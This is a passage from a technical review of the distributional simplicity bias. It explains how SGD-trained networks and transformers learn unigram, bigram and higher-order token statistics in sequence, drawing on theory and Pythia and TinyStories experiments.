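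*Asymptotics of SGD in Sequence-Single Index Models and Single-Layer Attention Networks* (Arnaboldi, Loureiro and colleagues, 2025) extends the exponent to sequences, using a simplified attention layer. Each token is a random vector with $d$ entries, and the target depends on how far each token points in one hidden direction. If the target is the product of these values for two tokens, the exponent is 2. For four tokens it is 4, and the number of examples needed rises from about $d\log^2 d$ to $d^3$. The exponent doesn't depend on the distance between the tokens, and positional information can only lower it. So the theory concerns the degree of an interaction and gives no reason for a model to learn adjacent pairs before distant ones. It also assumes that tokens are independent of one another, which is never true of text.

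### How low orders speed up high ones

So far each direction has its own clock. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, studied targets in which one term can help with the next. Their inputs include $d$ independent fair coin flips with values +1 and −1, of which only a few matter. Compare two targets:

$$z_1 + z_1z_2 + z_1z_2z_3 + z_1z_2z_3z_4 \qquad\text{and}\qquad z_1z_2z_3z_4.$$

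Both functions depend on the same four coordinates and contain a product of all four, but the first takes about $d$ steps to learn and the second about $d^3$. For the first function, the initial gradient points clearly to $z_1$. Once the network has learned $z_1$, the term $z_1z_2$ makes $z_2$ easy to learn, and each later term does the same for the next coordinate. For the second, the network has to learn all four coordinates at once, and the initial gradient's correlation with them is only of order $d^{-3/2}$.

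Abbe and colleagues measure this difference by the leap. To compute it, put the terms of the target in some order and count how many new coordinates each term adds to those already present. The largest such count is the leap for that order, and the leap of the target is the smallest value that any order achieves. The staircase has leap 1 and the lone product leap 4. Adding $z_1z_2$ to the lone product reduces its leap to 2. The conjecture is that, up to logarithmic factors, a target with leap $\ell$ takes

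$$d^{\,\max(\ell-1,\,1)}$$

steps on fresh examples.

In one simulation with $d = 100$ inputs, the target was the sum of $z_1$ and the products of the first 5, 9 and 14 coordinates. In order, these terms introduce 1, 4, 4 and 5 new coordinates. The network learned the terms one after another, in roughly $d$, $d^3$, $d^3$ and $d^4$ steps, with long pauses between them. The proof is narrower than the conjecture and covers only two-layer networks with Gaussian inputs, a restricted class of targets, and a modified form of SGD that trains one layer at a time.

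The three-token language from the first section is a staircase. Given the first two tokens, the average value of the third is $0.4 + 0.3\,s_2 + 0.2\,s_1s_2$, and each term adds at most one new token. Deleting the middle term raises the leap to 2, which increases the estimated number of training steps by only a logarithmic factor. But if the next token depended only on the product of three tokens somewhere among 2,048 random ones, the leap would be 3 and the estimate would be about 4 million steps instead of about 2,000.

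For these targets, a high-order term that stands alone takes a long time to learn because of its order, and learning lower-order terms first doesn't help. A high-order term at the top of a staircase can be learned as quickly as the lowest-order term, up to constant factors, but the network has to learn the lower terms first.

The help need not come from the target. It can also come from the inputs, as Bardone and Goldt found when they changed their two-direction model so that an input's position along $u$ was correlated with the cluster it belonged to along $v$. Write $\alpha_u$ and $\alpha_v$ for the neuron's overlaps with the two directions. Leaving out small corrections, they change early in training as

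$$\dot\alpha_u = 2c_{20}\,\alpha_u + c_{11}\,\alpha_v, \qquad \dot\alpha_v = c_{11}\,\alpha_u + 4c_{04}\,\alpha_v^3 .$$

Without the correlation, $c_{11}$ is zero and $\alpha_v$ grows only through a term proportional to $\alpha_v^3$. Both overlaps start near $1/\sqrt d$, so the push towards $v$ is weaker than the push towards $u$ by a factor of about $d$. With a positive correlation, even a weak one, $\alpha_u$ makes $\alpha_v$ grow at the same pace, and about $d\log^2 d$ examples are enough to learn both directions. For a single neuron, this result requires the two overlaps to start with the same sign, which happens in half of all runs, but wide networks didn't have this problem in simulations.

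With the correlation, a two-layer network with 128 inputs began using higher-order statistics after about 10,000 steps instead of more than a million. The long plateaus disappeared, and the loss fell as smoothly as it does on CIFAR-10. This is partly because the correlation also leaves a trace of $v$ in the covariance, which gives the network a head start. Bardone and Goldt tested whether this was the whole explanation by evaluating the network on Gaussian data with the same mean and covariance. Its error there diverged from its error on the full data after about 10,000 steps, so by then it was using the higher orders themselves. Bardone and colleagues later proved a similar result for a simple denoising network. It needs a number of examples proportional to $d$ to learn pairwise statistics and at least on the order of $d^3$ to learn the fourth cumulant, but only on the order of $d$ for the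 cumulant if the two are correlated.

Natural text probably resembles the correlated case. A common trigram such as "one of the" contains two common bigrams, so a network that has learned the bigrams has already found most of the relevant tokens. That would fit the behavior of real language models, whose average loss falls smoothly as they move from one order to the next without long pauses.

All these step counts assume that the learner sees each example once. Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks*, proved that reusing examples can greatly reduce the number of steps needed. Their networks learned the hidden direction of a target with information exponent 3 in two steps on the same large batch, while two steps on fresh batches made no progress. The second pass in effect applies a further function to the target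 values, and the transformed values can correlate with the input directly even where the original values don't. The finding disproved a conjecture of Abbe and colleagues about reused data. Targets with certain symmetries, such as one with exponent 4 that takes the same value for an input and its negative, still could not be learned in any fixed number of steps. *The Generative Leap* (2025) continues a line of work that replaces the information exponent with a generative exponent, which allows for such transformations of the target and governs SGD with reused samples.

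Pretraining lies between the two cases. The Pythia models went through their corpus little more than once, but common phrases recur in it constantly. The exact powers of $d$ are therefore a poor guide to language models. The more robust result is that, at a random start, a low-order signal gives a much more useful gradient than a high-order signal on its own.

### Expanding the loss in moments

To apply the idea to deep networks and to text, Belrose and colleagues took a different route. They left the weights alone and expanded the loss in the inputs. For an input with one coordinate $x$ and mean $\mu$, the Taylor expansion of the average loss is

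$$\mathbb{E}[L(x)] = L(\mu) + \tfrac{1}{2}L''(\mu)\,\mathbb{E}[(x-\mu)^2] + \tfrac{1}{6}L'''(\mu)\,\mathbb{E}[(x-\mu)^3] + \dots$$

The first-order term vanishes because deviations from the mean average to zero. With many coordinates, the same expansion is

$$\mathbb{E}[L(\mathbf x)] = \sum_{\alpha} \frac{(\partial^\alpha L)(\boldsymbol\mu)}{\alpha!}\;\mathbb{E}\big[(\mathbf x-\boldsymbol\mu)^\alpha\big],$$

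where $\alpha$ lists how often each coordinate occurs in a product and $\alpha!$ is the product of the factorials of these numbers. Every term is a derivative, which depends on the network, times a moment about the mean, which depends on the data. If the terms above order $k$ are negligible, the network has the same loss on any two datasets that share their moments up to order $k$. It is then insensitive to everything else in the data.

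Belrose and colleagues argue that the high-order terms are negligible at first. They scale the inputs to lie between 0 and 1. A product of such numbers is never larger than any of its factors, so the moments shrink as the order rises. There are exponentially more moments at higher orders, but if the coordinates are independent, the individual moments also shrink exponentially, and the two effects roughly cancel. The factorial in the denominator then makes the high-order terms fade quickly, as long as the derivatives are "reasonably well-behaved" at initialisation. During training, the derivatives become correlated with the moments they multiply, which can inflate the higher terms. It then "seems natural to suppose" that the second-order term becomes important first, then the third-order term, and so on up. The low-order terms also make up most of the initial loss, so gradient descent plausibly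 works on them until it can't easily reduce the loss further that way.

For text, the theorem from the first section lets us write the expansion as a sum over n-gram statistics, where the tokens in an n-gram need not be adjacent. The converse also holds, so every such statistic is a moment. Because repeating a factor in a moment doesn't change its value, many high-order terms of the expansion contain only low-order n-gram statistics.

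A count shows how fast the derivatives must shrink for the factorial argument to hold. If we expand around zero instead of the mean, the moments are plain probabilities. For any choice of $n$ positions, the probabilities of all possible token combinations add up to one, so the moments of order $n$, taken over distinct positions, add up to the number of ways to choose $n$ positions. In a sequence of 2,048 tokens, this is 2,048 for single tokens, about 2.1 million for pairs and about 1.4 billion for triples. The denominator doesn't offset this growth, because $\alpha!$ equals 1 when all the factors are different. The sums grow by a factor of several hundred or more at each of these steps, so high orders will dominate the expansion unless the derivatives shrink faster than the sums grow.

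The derivatives may well shrink fast enough to offset the growing number of terms. If a network starts out by averaging over all $N$ positions, each token has a weight of about $1/N$, and a derivative with respect to $n$ tokens is of order $1/N^n$. There are about $N^n/n!$ ways to choose the positions, so the total for order $n$ is about $1/n!$, as the argument requires. In that case, the bias comes from how the network combines its inputs at the start of training rather than from the Taylor series itself. Belrose and colleagues offer the argument as intuition and don't claim to have proved it.

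### What it means to use a statistic

The expansion suggests a test for whether a network uses only statistics up to order $k$. If it does, changing the low-order statistics of examples from class A to match those of class B should make the network classify them as B, and deleting everything above order $k$ should not hurt its performance. Belrose and colleagues call the first intervention grafting. For the second, they draw synthetic data from the maximum-entropy distribution, which is the most random distribution with the required low-order statistics.

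Image classifiers met both criteria early in training but stopped meeting them later. When CIFAR-10 images were given the means and covariances of another class, one architecture assigned over 40% of them to that class after 1,024 steps, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. Accuracy on synthetic images with only first-order statistics peaked before accuracy on those with second-order statistics, and by the end of training it often fell below chance. Early in training, some models classified images of independently drawn pixels more accurately than real images. The exception was a dataset of photographed house numbers, on which no model ever beat guessing on the first-order images. Belrose and colleagues suspect that its colours and fonts vary too much for first-order statistics to identify a digit.

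### Pythia models on n-gram text

Belrose and colleagues applied only the second criterion to language. They counted unigrams and bigrams in the entire Pile and used these counts to generate sequences of 2,049 tokens. Each token in the unigram text is drawn at random according to its frequency, while each token in the bigram text depends only on the one before it. They generated trigram and 4-gram text using counts from part of the corpus. They then measured the loss of Pythia models of all sizes on 4,096 such sequences at successive checkpoints.

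On average, the loss on such text cannot fall below the entropy of the source, which is 2.89 bits per byte for the unigram text and 2.04 for the bigram text. The excess loss measures how far the model's predictions are from the n-gram model's. Unlike the correlations in the previous section, this comparison takes scale into account.

The three-token language shows what to expect from a learner that learns lower orders before higher ones. The table gives each exact predictor's average loss on the third token, in bits. In the unigram text, the third token is independent of the other two, and in the bigram text it depends only on the second.

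| Predictor | Unigram text | Bigram text | Original language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform guess | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Unigram model | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| Bigram model | 0.967 | 0.801 | 0.801 |
| Trigram model | 1.048 | 0.852 | 0.756 |

On unigram text, the loss falls once and then rises, because the better predictors rely on dependencies that the text doesn't contain. On bigram text, the loss starts to rise one stage later.

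The Pythia models followed this pattern at first. Their losses on unigram and bigram text fell steeply and reached a trough between steps 64 and 256. The unigram loss reached its trough first, and at a higher value. Both losses then rose until about step 1,024, though by less than they had fallen. Different random seeds barely changed the curves. Belrose and colleagues also retrained two small models with a much longer warm-up, the initial period in which the learning rate gradually increases, and found no consistent effect on the shape of the curves.

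The evidence is weaker for higher orders. The losses on trigram and 4-gram text never rose, although the trigram loss levelled off around when the unigram and bigram losses were rising. If the model had left a trigram stage as clearly as it left the bigram stage, the trigram loss would have risen at least slightly.

After step 1,024, the losses on unigram and bigram text fell again, which wouldn't be expected from the table and hadn't happened with the image classifiers. Belrose and colleagues attribute this to in-context learning. A sequence of 2,049 tokens is long enough for a model to detect the text's unusual statistics and adjust its predictions to them. The model would then be using in-context n-grams where it had earlier used corpus n-grams.

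If so, the loss should be lower towards the end of a sequence than near its beginning. Belrose and colleagues checked this at six checkpoints of the largest model. Early in training, the loss was the same at all positions. On unigram text, it declined somewhat along the sequence by step 1,000, and more after step 8,000. On bigram text, the decline appeared only after step 8,000. The timing fits the explanation well for unigrams but less well for bigrams, because the loss on bigram text had started to fall again thousands of steps earlier. They describe the evidence as correlational.

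The smaller models' loss on n-gram text rose again towards the end of training. Belrose and colleagues speculate that more sophisticated features displace the early n-gram knowledge, and that larger models have enough capacity to keep both. This seems to conflict with the finding of Michaelov and colleagues that larger models move further from low-order predictions than small ones do, but the two studies measured different things. On natural sentences, a large model can predict better by going beyond unigrams and bigrams. On long stretches of random n-gram text, it may do well because it is better at learning from the context, whether or not it has kept the corpus statistics.

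### What n-gram text cannot separate

The synthetic texts preserve only runs of consecutive tokens, so two tokens fifty places apart in the bigram text are almost independent. The bigram text therefore lacks all genuine interactions among three or more tokens and nearly all dependencies between distant pairs. When the loss on this text rises after step 256, the models may have begun to use trigrams, or equally they may have begun to use second-order statistics that skip positions, such as the tendency of a word to recur within a document. The moment argument predicts that models learn distant pairs before triples, but this experiment can't test that. A test requires synthetic text that keeps all pairs, near and far, which is the approach of Rende and colleagues.

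The experiment also didn't test grafting on language. Low loss on unigram text shows that a model can perform well without higher-order statistics, but not that changing the token frequencies would change its predictions, as the first criterion requires.

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, regard the distributional simplicity bias as a promising basis for a theory of training, but raise the possibility that the real bias is towards patterns that occur disproportionately often. Networks would then learn low-order statistics first only because frequent patterns in natural data happen to be of low order. The two explanations are hard to separate in text because a combination of tokens can never be more frequent than any of its parts, which is the inequality the factorial argument starts from.

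The frequency and order explanations make different predictions when one compares different tokens. "One of the" is far more common in English than most bigrams. If only frequency matters, a network should learn this trigram before it learns a rare pair. If order matters in its own right, the pair has an advantage that frequency doesn't explain. Chang and colleagues found that frequency largely determined when their models learned to predict a token, which supports the frequency explanation. But they averaged over each token's contexts, so their result doesn't settle which of two particular combinations a network learns first.

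## What the gradient contains in the first training steps

Whether a network learns "one of the" before a rare pair of tokens depends on how strongly the gradient pushes it towards each. At the start of training, we can calculate this push exactly because the model's predictions don't depend on the input yet.

### Residual times feature

Let $f_k$ be the model's score for token $k$ and $\hat p_k$ the probability that the softmax function gives it. If the next token is $y$, the loss, in natural logarithms, is

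$$\ell = -\log \hat p_y = -f_y + \log \sum_j e^{f_j}.$$

When $f_k$ rises slightly, the last term changes at the rate $e^{f_k}/\sum_j e^{f_j}$, which is $\hat p_k$ again. The first term changes only if $k$ is the token that came next. Therefore

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial f_k} = \hat p_k - \mathbb 1[y=k],$$

where $\mathbb 1[y=k]$ is 1 if $k$ came next and 0 otherwise. Averaged over the text, this is the prediction residual: the model's probability minus the true one.

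Now suppose that each score is a weighted sum of features, $f_k = \sum_j W_{jk}x_j$, where a feature is any number computed from the context. By the chain rule, the gradient for each weight is the average of the residual times the feature:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{jk}} = \mathbb E\big[(\hat p_k - \mathbb 1[y=k])\,x_j\big].$$

If all weights are zero, every token has probability $1/M$, where $M$ is the size of the vocabulary. Take a feature that is 1 when a certain context $c$ is present and 0 otherwise. One step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ then gives the weight from $c$ to token $k$ the value

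$$W_{ck} = \eta\Big(p(c,k) - \frac{p(c)}{M}\Big) = \eta\, p(c)\Big(p(k\mid c) - \frac1M\Big).$$

Here $p(c,k)$ is the share of positions in the corpus where $k$ follows $c$. The first step therefore copies corpus counts into the weights, after subtracting what a uniform guess would predict.

The length of $c$ doesn't appear in this formula. A learner with a separate feature for every pair of preceding tokens would get a larger gradient towards predicting "the" after "one of" than towards predicting the second token of a rare bigram, so the frequency explanation is right for that learner. The order of an interaction matters only indirectly, because longer contexts are rarer and because a real network doesn't start with features for them.

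Bietti and colleagues derived the same formula for a weight matrix between fixed input and output embeddings. The gradient is a sum of products of one output embedding and one input embedding, each weighted by a residual. If the embeddings are nearly perpendicular, the matrix works as an associative memory, and one can read the strength of each token pair from it separately. Training only this matrix is a convex problem, so gradient descent with suitable step sizes approaches the true bigram probabilities.

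### Signal size in the coin-flip language

In the three-token language, the third token is +1 with probability $\tfrac12(1 + 0.4 + 0.3\,s_2 + 0.2\,s_1s_2)$. Suppose a learner has the features 1, $s_2$ and $s_1s_2$. With two possible tokens, only the difference between their scores matters, so a single score $f = w_0 + w_1 s_2 + w_2 s_1 s_2$ is enough. The learner's probability of +1 is then $1/(1+e^{-f})$.

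When all three weights are zero, the learner predicts one half, and its residual is $-s_3/2$. Gradient descent therefore pushes the weights by half the averages of $s_3$, $s_2s_3$ and $s_1s_2s_3$. These pushes are 0.2 for the unigram weight, 0.15 for the bigram weight and 0.1 for the trigram weight.

That order comes entirely from the coefficients. If the coefficient of $s_2$ is 0.1 and that of $s_1s_2$ is 0.4, the pushes are 0.2, 0.05 and 0.2. The three-token term then grows as fast as the unigram term and four times as fast as the two-token term. Learning larger signals first therefore favours low orders only if the low-order signals in the data are larger.

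Even in the original language, the unequal pushes don't produce stages. While $f$ is small, the predicted probability is about $\tfrac12 + f/4$, so the push on a weight $w$ whose term has coefficient $a$ is about $a/2 - w/4$. If $t$ is the number of steps times the learning rate, the solution is

$$w(t) = 2a\,(1 - e^{-t/4}).$$

A larger coefficient gives its weight a larger initial gradient, but the weight also has to change more. All three weights reach half their final values at the same time, so this learner follows the smooth path and is never a unigram or bigram model.

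Transformers learn features at different speeds for two reasons. First, features differ in how often they are active. A feature that is 1 only in context $c$ contributes to the gradient at a fraction $p(c)$ of positions, so its weights approach their final values at a rate proportional to $p(c)$. Second, a coefficient can be a product of several small weights, which can cause long plateaus in training.

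### A transformer that starts near zero

Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, calculated the early weights of a transformer trained on natural text. Their model consists of attention layers with one head each and has no feed-forward layers or bias terms. Every token enters as its one-hot vector, so each weight matrix has one row and one column per token. With a single layer and row vectors, the scores at position $t$ are

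$$f_t = \Big(x_t + \sum_{r\le t} a_{tr}\,x_r V\Big)\,U, \qquad a_{tr} \propto \exp\big(x_t A x_r^\top + P_{t-r}\big).$$

$U$ is the output matrix, $V$ the value matrix and $A$ the attention matrix, which combines queries and keys. $P$ holds one weight for each distance between positions. Im and colleagues trained all four together by gradient descent on the whole dataset.

Starting from zero, the matrices can't all begin to move at once, because the residual reaches the earlier parts of the network only through the later ones:

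- In the first step, only $U$ changes. The gradient for $V$ contains $U$ as a factor and the gradient for $A$ contains both $U$ and $V$, so both are zero.
- In the second step, $U$ is no longer zero and $V$ starts to grow. The gradient for $A$ is still zero.
- In the third step, $A$ and $P$ start to grow.

After the first step, $U = \eta B$, where $B_{ij} = p(i,j) - p(i)/M$ is the table of centred bigram counts derived above. In TinyStories, the row of $B$ for "red" has high entries for "ball", "truck" and "dress".

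The leading term of the value matrix $V$ is $\Phi^\top B^\top$, where $\Phi$ is a second table. Its entry for tokens $i$ and $j$ measures how often $j$ occurs anywhere before $i$, averaged over positions and again centred. For example, its row for "fish" has high entries for "pond", "lake" and "boat". If "pond" has occurred, $\Phi^\top$ gives a high weight to "fish", and $B^\top$ then gives a high weight to words that often come directly before "fish". The output matrix uses those words to raise the scores of "fish" and other words that follow them.

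The theorem gives the size of each matrix after $n$ steps. The table lists the leading terms and how far the matrices can be from them at most, in Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries).

| Matrix | Leading term | Error at most |
|---|---|---|
| Output $U$ | $n\eta\, B$ | $3n^2\eta^2$ |
| Value $V$, every layer | $\tfrac{n(n-1)}{2}\eta^2\, \Phi^\top B^\top$ | $12n^3\eta^3$ |
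| Attention $A$, every layer | $\big(3\tbinom n4 + 2\tbinom n3\big)\eta^4\, Q$ | $13n^5\eta^5T$ |

$T$ is the sequence length, and $Q$ is a table of scores for how useful one token is for predicting what follows another. The position weights $P$ grow at the same rate as $A$. The coefficients come from adding up the updates over $n$ steps. The gradient for $V$ is proportional to the current size of $U$, which is $0, \eta, 2\eta$ and so on, and these values add up to $n(n-1)\eta/2$. The other factor of $\eta$ appears because each update is multiplied by the learning rate.

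After five steps with a learning rate of 0.01, the coefficients are 0.05 for the output matrix, 0.001 for the value matrices and 0.00000035 for the attention matrices. The effects on the predictions differ even more, because the context reaches the output through both $V$ and $U$, so their coefficients multiply. The direct path from the current token has a coefficient of 0.05, while the path through the averaged context has a coefficient of 0.00005. Any departure from equal attention changes the context path by less than a millionth of its size.

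This matters for interaction degree as well as context length. While attention is nearly equal across tokens, each candidate's score is one term for the current token plus the average of one term for every token so far. This is the two-body form of Rende and colleagues, which uses distant tokens but no higher-degree interactions. $B$ and $\Phi$ also contain only pair counts. $Q$ is the first table that depends jointly on the current token, an earlier token and the next token.

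### The conditions of the theorem

The formal version of the theorem allows random initial weights, but they must be extremely small. Im and colleagues draw them from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of at most $\eta^2/(T^2M)$. With a learning rate of 0.01, sequences of 100 tokens and a vocabulary of 3,000 words, this limit is about $3\times10^{-12}$. Bietti and colleagues use random matrices with a more usual standard deviation of about 0.09.

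The vocabulary must contain at least 500 tokens and at least as many tokens as the sequence has positions. $T$ must be at least 60, and the number of layers $L$ at most $\sqrt T/4$. The learning rate must be at least $1/T$, and the number of steps must satisfy

$$n\eta \le \min\Big(\frac{1}{12L},\ \frac{5}{8\sqrt T}\Big).$$

Five steps at 0.01 meet these conditions only for a single layer and sequences of 100 to 156 tokens.

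Even then, the error bounds are large compared with the leading terms. For the output matrix, the bound is 0.0075 and the leading term is 0.05 times the norm of $B$, so the bound is smaller only if that norm exceeds 0.15. The norm of $B$ is at most the square root of the share of the most common bigram, so that bigram would have to make up more than 2.25% of the corpus. In ordinary English, even "of the" is rarer than that. In general, the bound is smaller than the leading term only when $n\eta$ is below a third of the norm of $B$.

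For the value matrices, the bound after five steps is 0.0015. The leading term is at most 0.001, because the norms of $B$ and $\Phi$ can't exceed 1. The bound is smaller than the leading term only if $n\eta$ is less than about 1/24 of the norm of $\Phi^\top B^\top$.

For the attention matrices, the gap can't be closed under the conditions for random initial weights. The norm of $Q$ is also at most 1, and the learning rate must be at least $1/T$, so the bound is more than a thousand times the leading term for any number of steps. With zero initial weights, the learning rate can be lower, but closing the gap would require a rate below roughly $1/(1000\,T)$.

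When training starts from zero weights, the output matrix moves first, then the value matrices, then the attention matrices. This order holds exactly. For one layer, the proof also gives much tighter bounds after two steps, $\eta^2/\sqrt M$ for the output matrix and $2\eta^3/\sqrt M$ for the value matrix. The theorem therefore establishes the order in which the parts start to learn, but whether they keep following the formulas is largely an experimental question.

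### How well trained weights matched

Im and colleagues trained a three-layer version on TinyStories with a vocabulary of 3,000 words and sequences of 200 tokens. They compared the weights with the leading terms using cosine similarity, which is 1 when one matrix is a positive multiple of the other and close to 0 for large, unrelated matrices.

With a learning rate of 0.005, the similarity stayed at or above 0.998 for every type of matrix over 100 passes through the data, or about 3,200 steps. The theorem covers only the first five steps. A version with 10,000 word fragments instead of whole words gave similar values over ten passes.

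The match is less surprising given how little the scores would have grown. If the formula still held after 3,200 steps, a bigram that makes up 1% of the corpus would have gained a score of about 0.16, which raises its odds by only 17%. The model would still make nearly uniform predictions, so its residuals, and therefore the direction of the gradient, would hardly have changed.

The run with a learning rate of 0.05 is a harder test because it violates the theorem's condition from the first step. The loss fell from 8.00, the value for a uniform guess among 3,000 words, to 5.35. All similarities were still at least 0.9 after 30 passes and above 0.7 after 100.

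Im and colleagues then removed each matrix's component along its leading term. Removing it from the output matrix raised the loss from 5.35 to 8.29, which is worse than guessing. Removing it from a single value matrix raised the loss to between 6.19 and 6.53, but removing it from a single attention matrix raised it to at most 5.36. The attention weights had the direction the theory predicted, but the model's output barely depended on it. Even after the loss had fallen by a third, the model relied mainly on the current token and a nearly uniform average of the context.

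They also examined Pythia-1.4B, which has many heads per layer, feed-forward layers and learned embeddings. Its weights don't correspond to single tokens, so they fed the model one token at a time and compared similarities between tokens inside the network with those in the theoretical matrices. Early in training, the two agreed closely for the token representations in all layers and for the attention weights in all layers but the first. The agreement then declined, starting in the earlier layers.

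This comparison is less direct because it tests which tokens the network treats as similar, not the weights themselves. Pythia was also trained with Adam, an optimiser that rescales the step for each weight, so it doesn't preserve the relative sizes in the theorem. The result still fits the gradient measurements of Wang and colleagues, in which unigram and bigram log-probability stood out first.

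### Why single-token frequencies come first

The theorem doesn't explain the unigram stage. The table $B$ contains unigram and bigram information together, and both enter the output matrix in the first step. To see how they could separate, take a language with two tokens, in which the shares of the four bigrams are 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. The first token makes up 70% of the text and the second 30%. If neighbouring tokens were independent, each share would be the product of two of these frequencies. The actual table is this product plus a remainder:

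$$\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.2\\0.2&0.1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.49&0.21\\0.21&0.09\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0.01&-0.01\\-0.01&0.01\end{pmatrix}.$$

The product contains only unigram information, and the remainder is what the bigrams add. Each is a single pattern, a column of numbers times a row of numbers, whose strength is called its singular value. The singular value is 0.58 for the product and 0.02 for the remainder. A uniform guess already accounts for part of the 0.58, so the network doesn't have to learn that part. Without it, the unigram pattern has a singular value of 0.22, still about eleven times the remainder's.

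*Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues, 2024) shows how such a difference affects learning speed in linear networks, which multiply the input by one or more weight matrices. With two layers and small initial weights, the network learns each pattern along an S-shaped curve, at a speed proportional to the pattern's singular value, provided that the patterns of the inputs and outputs line up. With a single layer, the speed depends only on how much the inputs vary along the pattern. The same distinction appeared in the coin-flip language, where the size of a signal didn't affect when a directly trained weight reached half its final value.

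The "optimal constant solution" in the title of Rubruck and colleagues' paper is the best prediction that ignores the input, which for a language model is the unigram distribution. They prove that linear networks learn this constant pattern fastest if the data have a certain symmetry, which natural text lacks. The bigram pattern can also be stronger than the constant one. For example, if the four possible pairs of two tokens have shares of 0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05, both tokens are equally common, so a uniform guess already matches the unigram frequencies. Only the bigram pattern, with a singular value of 0.4, is left to learn.

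An output bias favours unigrams more directly. It is a weight $b_k$ that the network adds to the score of token $k$ whatever the input, so its feature is always 1. After one step from zero, it is

$$b_k = \eta\Big(p(k) - \frac1M\Big).$$

The bigram weight for token $k$ after token $i$ is $\eta\,p(i)\,(p(k\mid i) - 1/M)$. Every position in the text contributes to the bias, but only a fraction $p(i)$ of positions contributes to the bigram weights of token $i$. For a token that makes up 1% of the text, a hundred times as many positions contribute to the bias as to the token's bigram weights, and for most tokens the ratio is far higher.

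A network doesn't need an explicit bias for this. Suppose that all token embeddings have a component $u$ in common and that the rest of each embedding has length one and is perpendicular to $u$ and to the rest of every other embedding. After one step on the output matrix, the score of $k$ following $i$ is

$$\eta\,\|u\|^2\Big(p(k) - \frac1M\Big) + \eta\,p(i)\Big(p(k\mid i) - \frac1M\Big).$$

The shared component works like a bias with strength $\|u\|^2$. If $\|u\|^2 = 0.1$ and token $i$ makes up 1% of the text, the unigram term still has ten times the weight of the bigram term.

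Rubruck and colleagues found that either bias terms or a part shared by the inputs can drive a network towards the average label. Linear networks with bias terms first moved towards the average label for every input, even though the biases started at zero. Linear networks without bias terms did not do this when their inputs were uncorrelated. Convolutional networks without bias terms still did it on ordinary images of handwritten digits, because images of different classes shared pixels. The effect disappeared when the researchers placed each class in a separate part of a larger image, so that different classes had no pixels in common.

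In the model of Im and colleagues, one-hot inputs are orthogonal and there is no bias term, so the direct path at first predicts an almost uniform distribution after a rare token rather than the unigram distribution. The averaged context is similar for many inputs and could act as a shared component, but its effect on the scores is only third order in the learning rate.

GPT-2 has a shared component because its last normalisation layer adds the same learned vector at every position. This fits the earliest output of Chang and colleagues' GPT-2 models, which consisted almost entirely of the most common tokens. It doesn't prove that the shared component causes the unigram stage, because nobody in these studies removed the shared components from a language model to see whether that stage disappears.

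### Corpus bigrams before in-context bigrams

The same gradient argument helps explain why a transformer learns corpus bigrams before in-context ones. Bietti and colleagues mixed the two in their Shakespeare data, where a few trigger characters have a new successor in each sequence. To track how each part of their two-layer transformer learns, they simplified the model by fixing the embeddings and several other matrices at random values. They trained only the two attention matrices, the output matrix of the second attention layer, and a linear feed-forward layer that can store the corpus bigrams.

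When these parts were trained together, the loss on ordinary characters fell quickly, and the feed-forward layer's predictions soon came close to the corpus bigrams. The loss on the characters that follow triggers took longer to fall. The output matrix of the second attention layer also improved early, but this helped little until the attention matrices had learned which tokens to attend to.

In a simplified calculation from the same paper, one gradient step stores the association between a predictive token and the right output. If the network can read that token directly, the association has a strength of about $\eta/N$, where $N$ is the vocabulary size. If the token is available only as part of an equal average over $T$ positions, the strength is about $\eta/(NT)$. The training sequences had 256 characters, so the in-context signal is weaker by a factor of 256. Predicting a corpus bigram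 requires only the current character, which the network can read directly from the first step.

Storing the association also isn't enough for the in-context task. The average contains the right successor, but nothing distinguishes it from all the other characters. Selecting it requires trained attention matrices, whose gradients depend on associations already stored in the output matrix.

Bietti and colleagues confirmed this dependence by freezing parts of the network for the first 300 steps, in runs that trained only on the tokens that follow triggers. The attention matrices learned nothing while the output matrix was frozen. The output matrix learned the right associations even with the attention matrices frozen at random values, though the network's predictions were poor. It was also easier to learn the second layer's attention matrix before the first layer's than the reverse. In a simpler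 setting, they showed that one gradient step on each matrix can produce an induction head, starting with the output matrix, then the second layer's attention matrix, then the first layer's.

The residual also explains how learning can move from one kind of bigram to the other. Once the feed-forward layer predicts the corpus bigrams well, the average residual on ordinary characters is close to zero, and most of the remaining gradient comes from the triggers. This shift doesn't require the network to learn anything about the context from the corpus bigrams. In the runs with frozen parts, the model learned the in-context task without a feed-forward layer or any training on ordinary characters.

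The time needed to learn the in-context task depends strongly on the data. Learning took longer with fewer triggers, with rare triggers, and when the triggers changed from sequence to sequence. Bietti and colleagues suspect that few or rare triggers slow the output matrix because it receives fewer useful examples, and that changing triggers slow the attention matrices because they must store more characters. Corpus and in-context bigrams therefore differ in frequency as well as in the number of tokens involved, and these experiments don't separate the two factors. Edelman and colleagues, whose data contain only in-context statistics, still found that models learned unigrams first, then bigrams and trigrams, with long plateaus in between.

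## How attention layers come to capture interactions among more tokens

Im and colleagues' calculation ends while attention is still nearly equal across tokens, before the network represents any interactions above degree two. To study what comes next, Rende and colleagues built a simplified attention network whose depth limits the degree of the interactions it can represent, and followed its layers through training. They then used the same kind of network to test which interactions ordinary transformers learn from text.

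Most of their work uses masked language modelling, in which a network predicts a hidden token from the tokens on both sides of it.

### One layer of factored attention

In ordinary attention, the weight between two positions depends on the tokens that stand there. Factored attention instead gives each pair of positions $i$ and $j$ a single trainable weight $A_{ij}$, which is the same for every input. A second set of weights, $V(\alpha,\beta)$, determines how a context token $\beta$ affects the score of a candidate $\alpha$. For a hidden token at position $i$, the score of $\alpha$ before the softmax is

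$$h_i(\alpha) = \sum_{j\neq i} A_{ij}\,V(\alpha, s_j).$$

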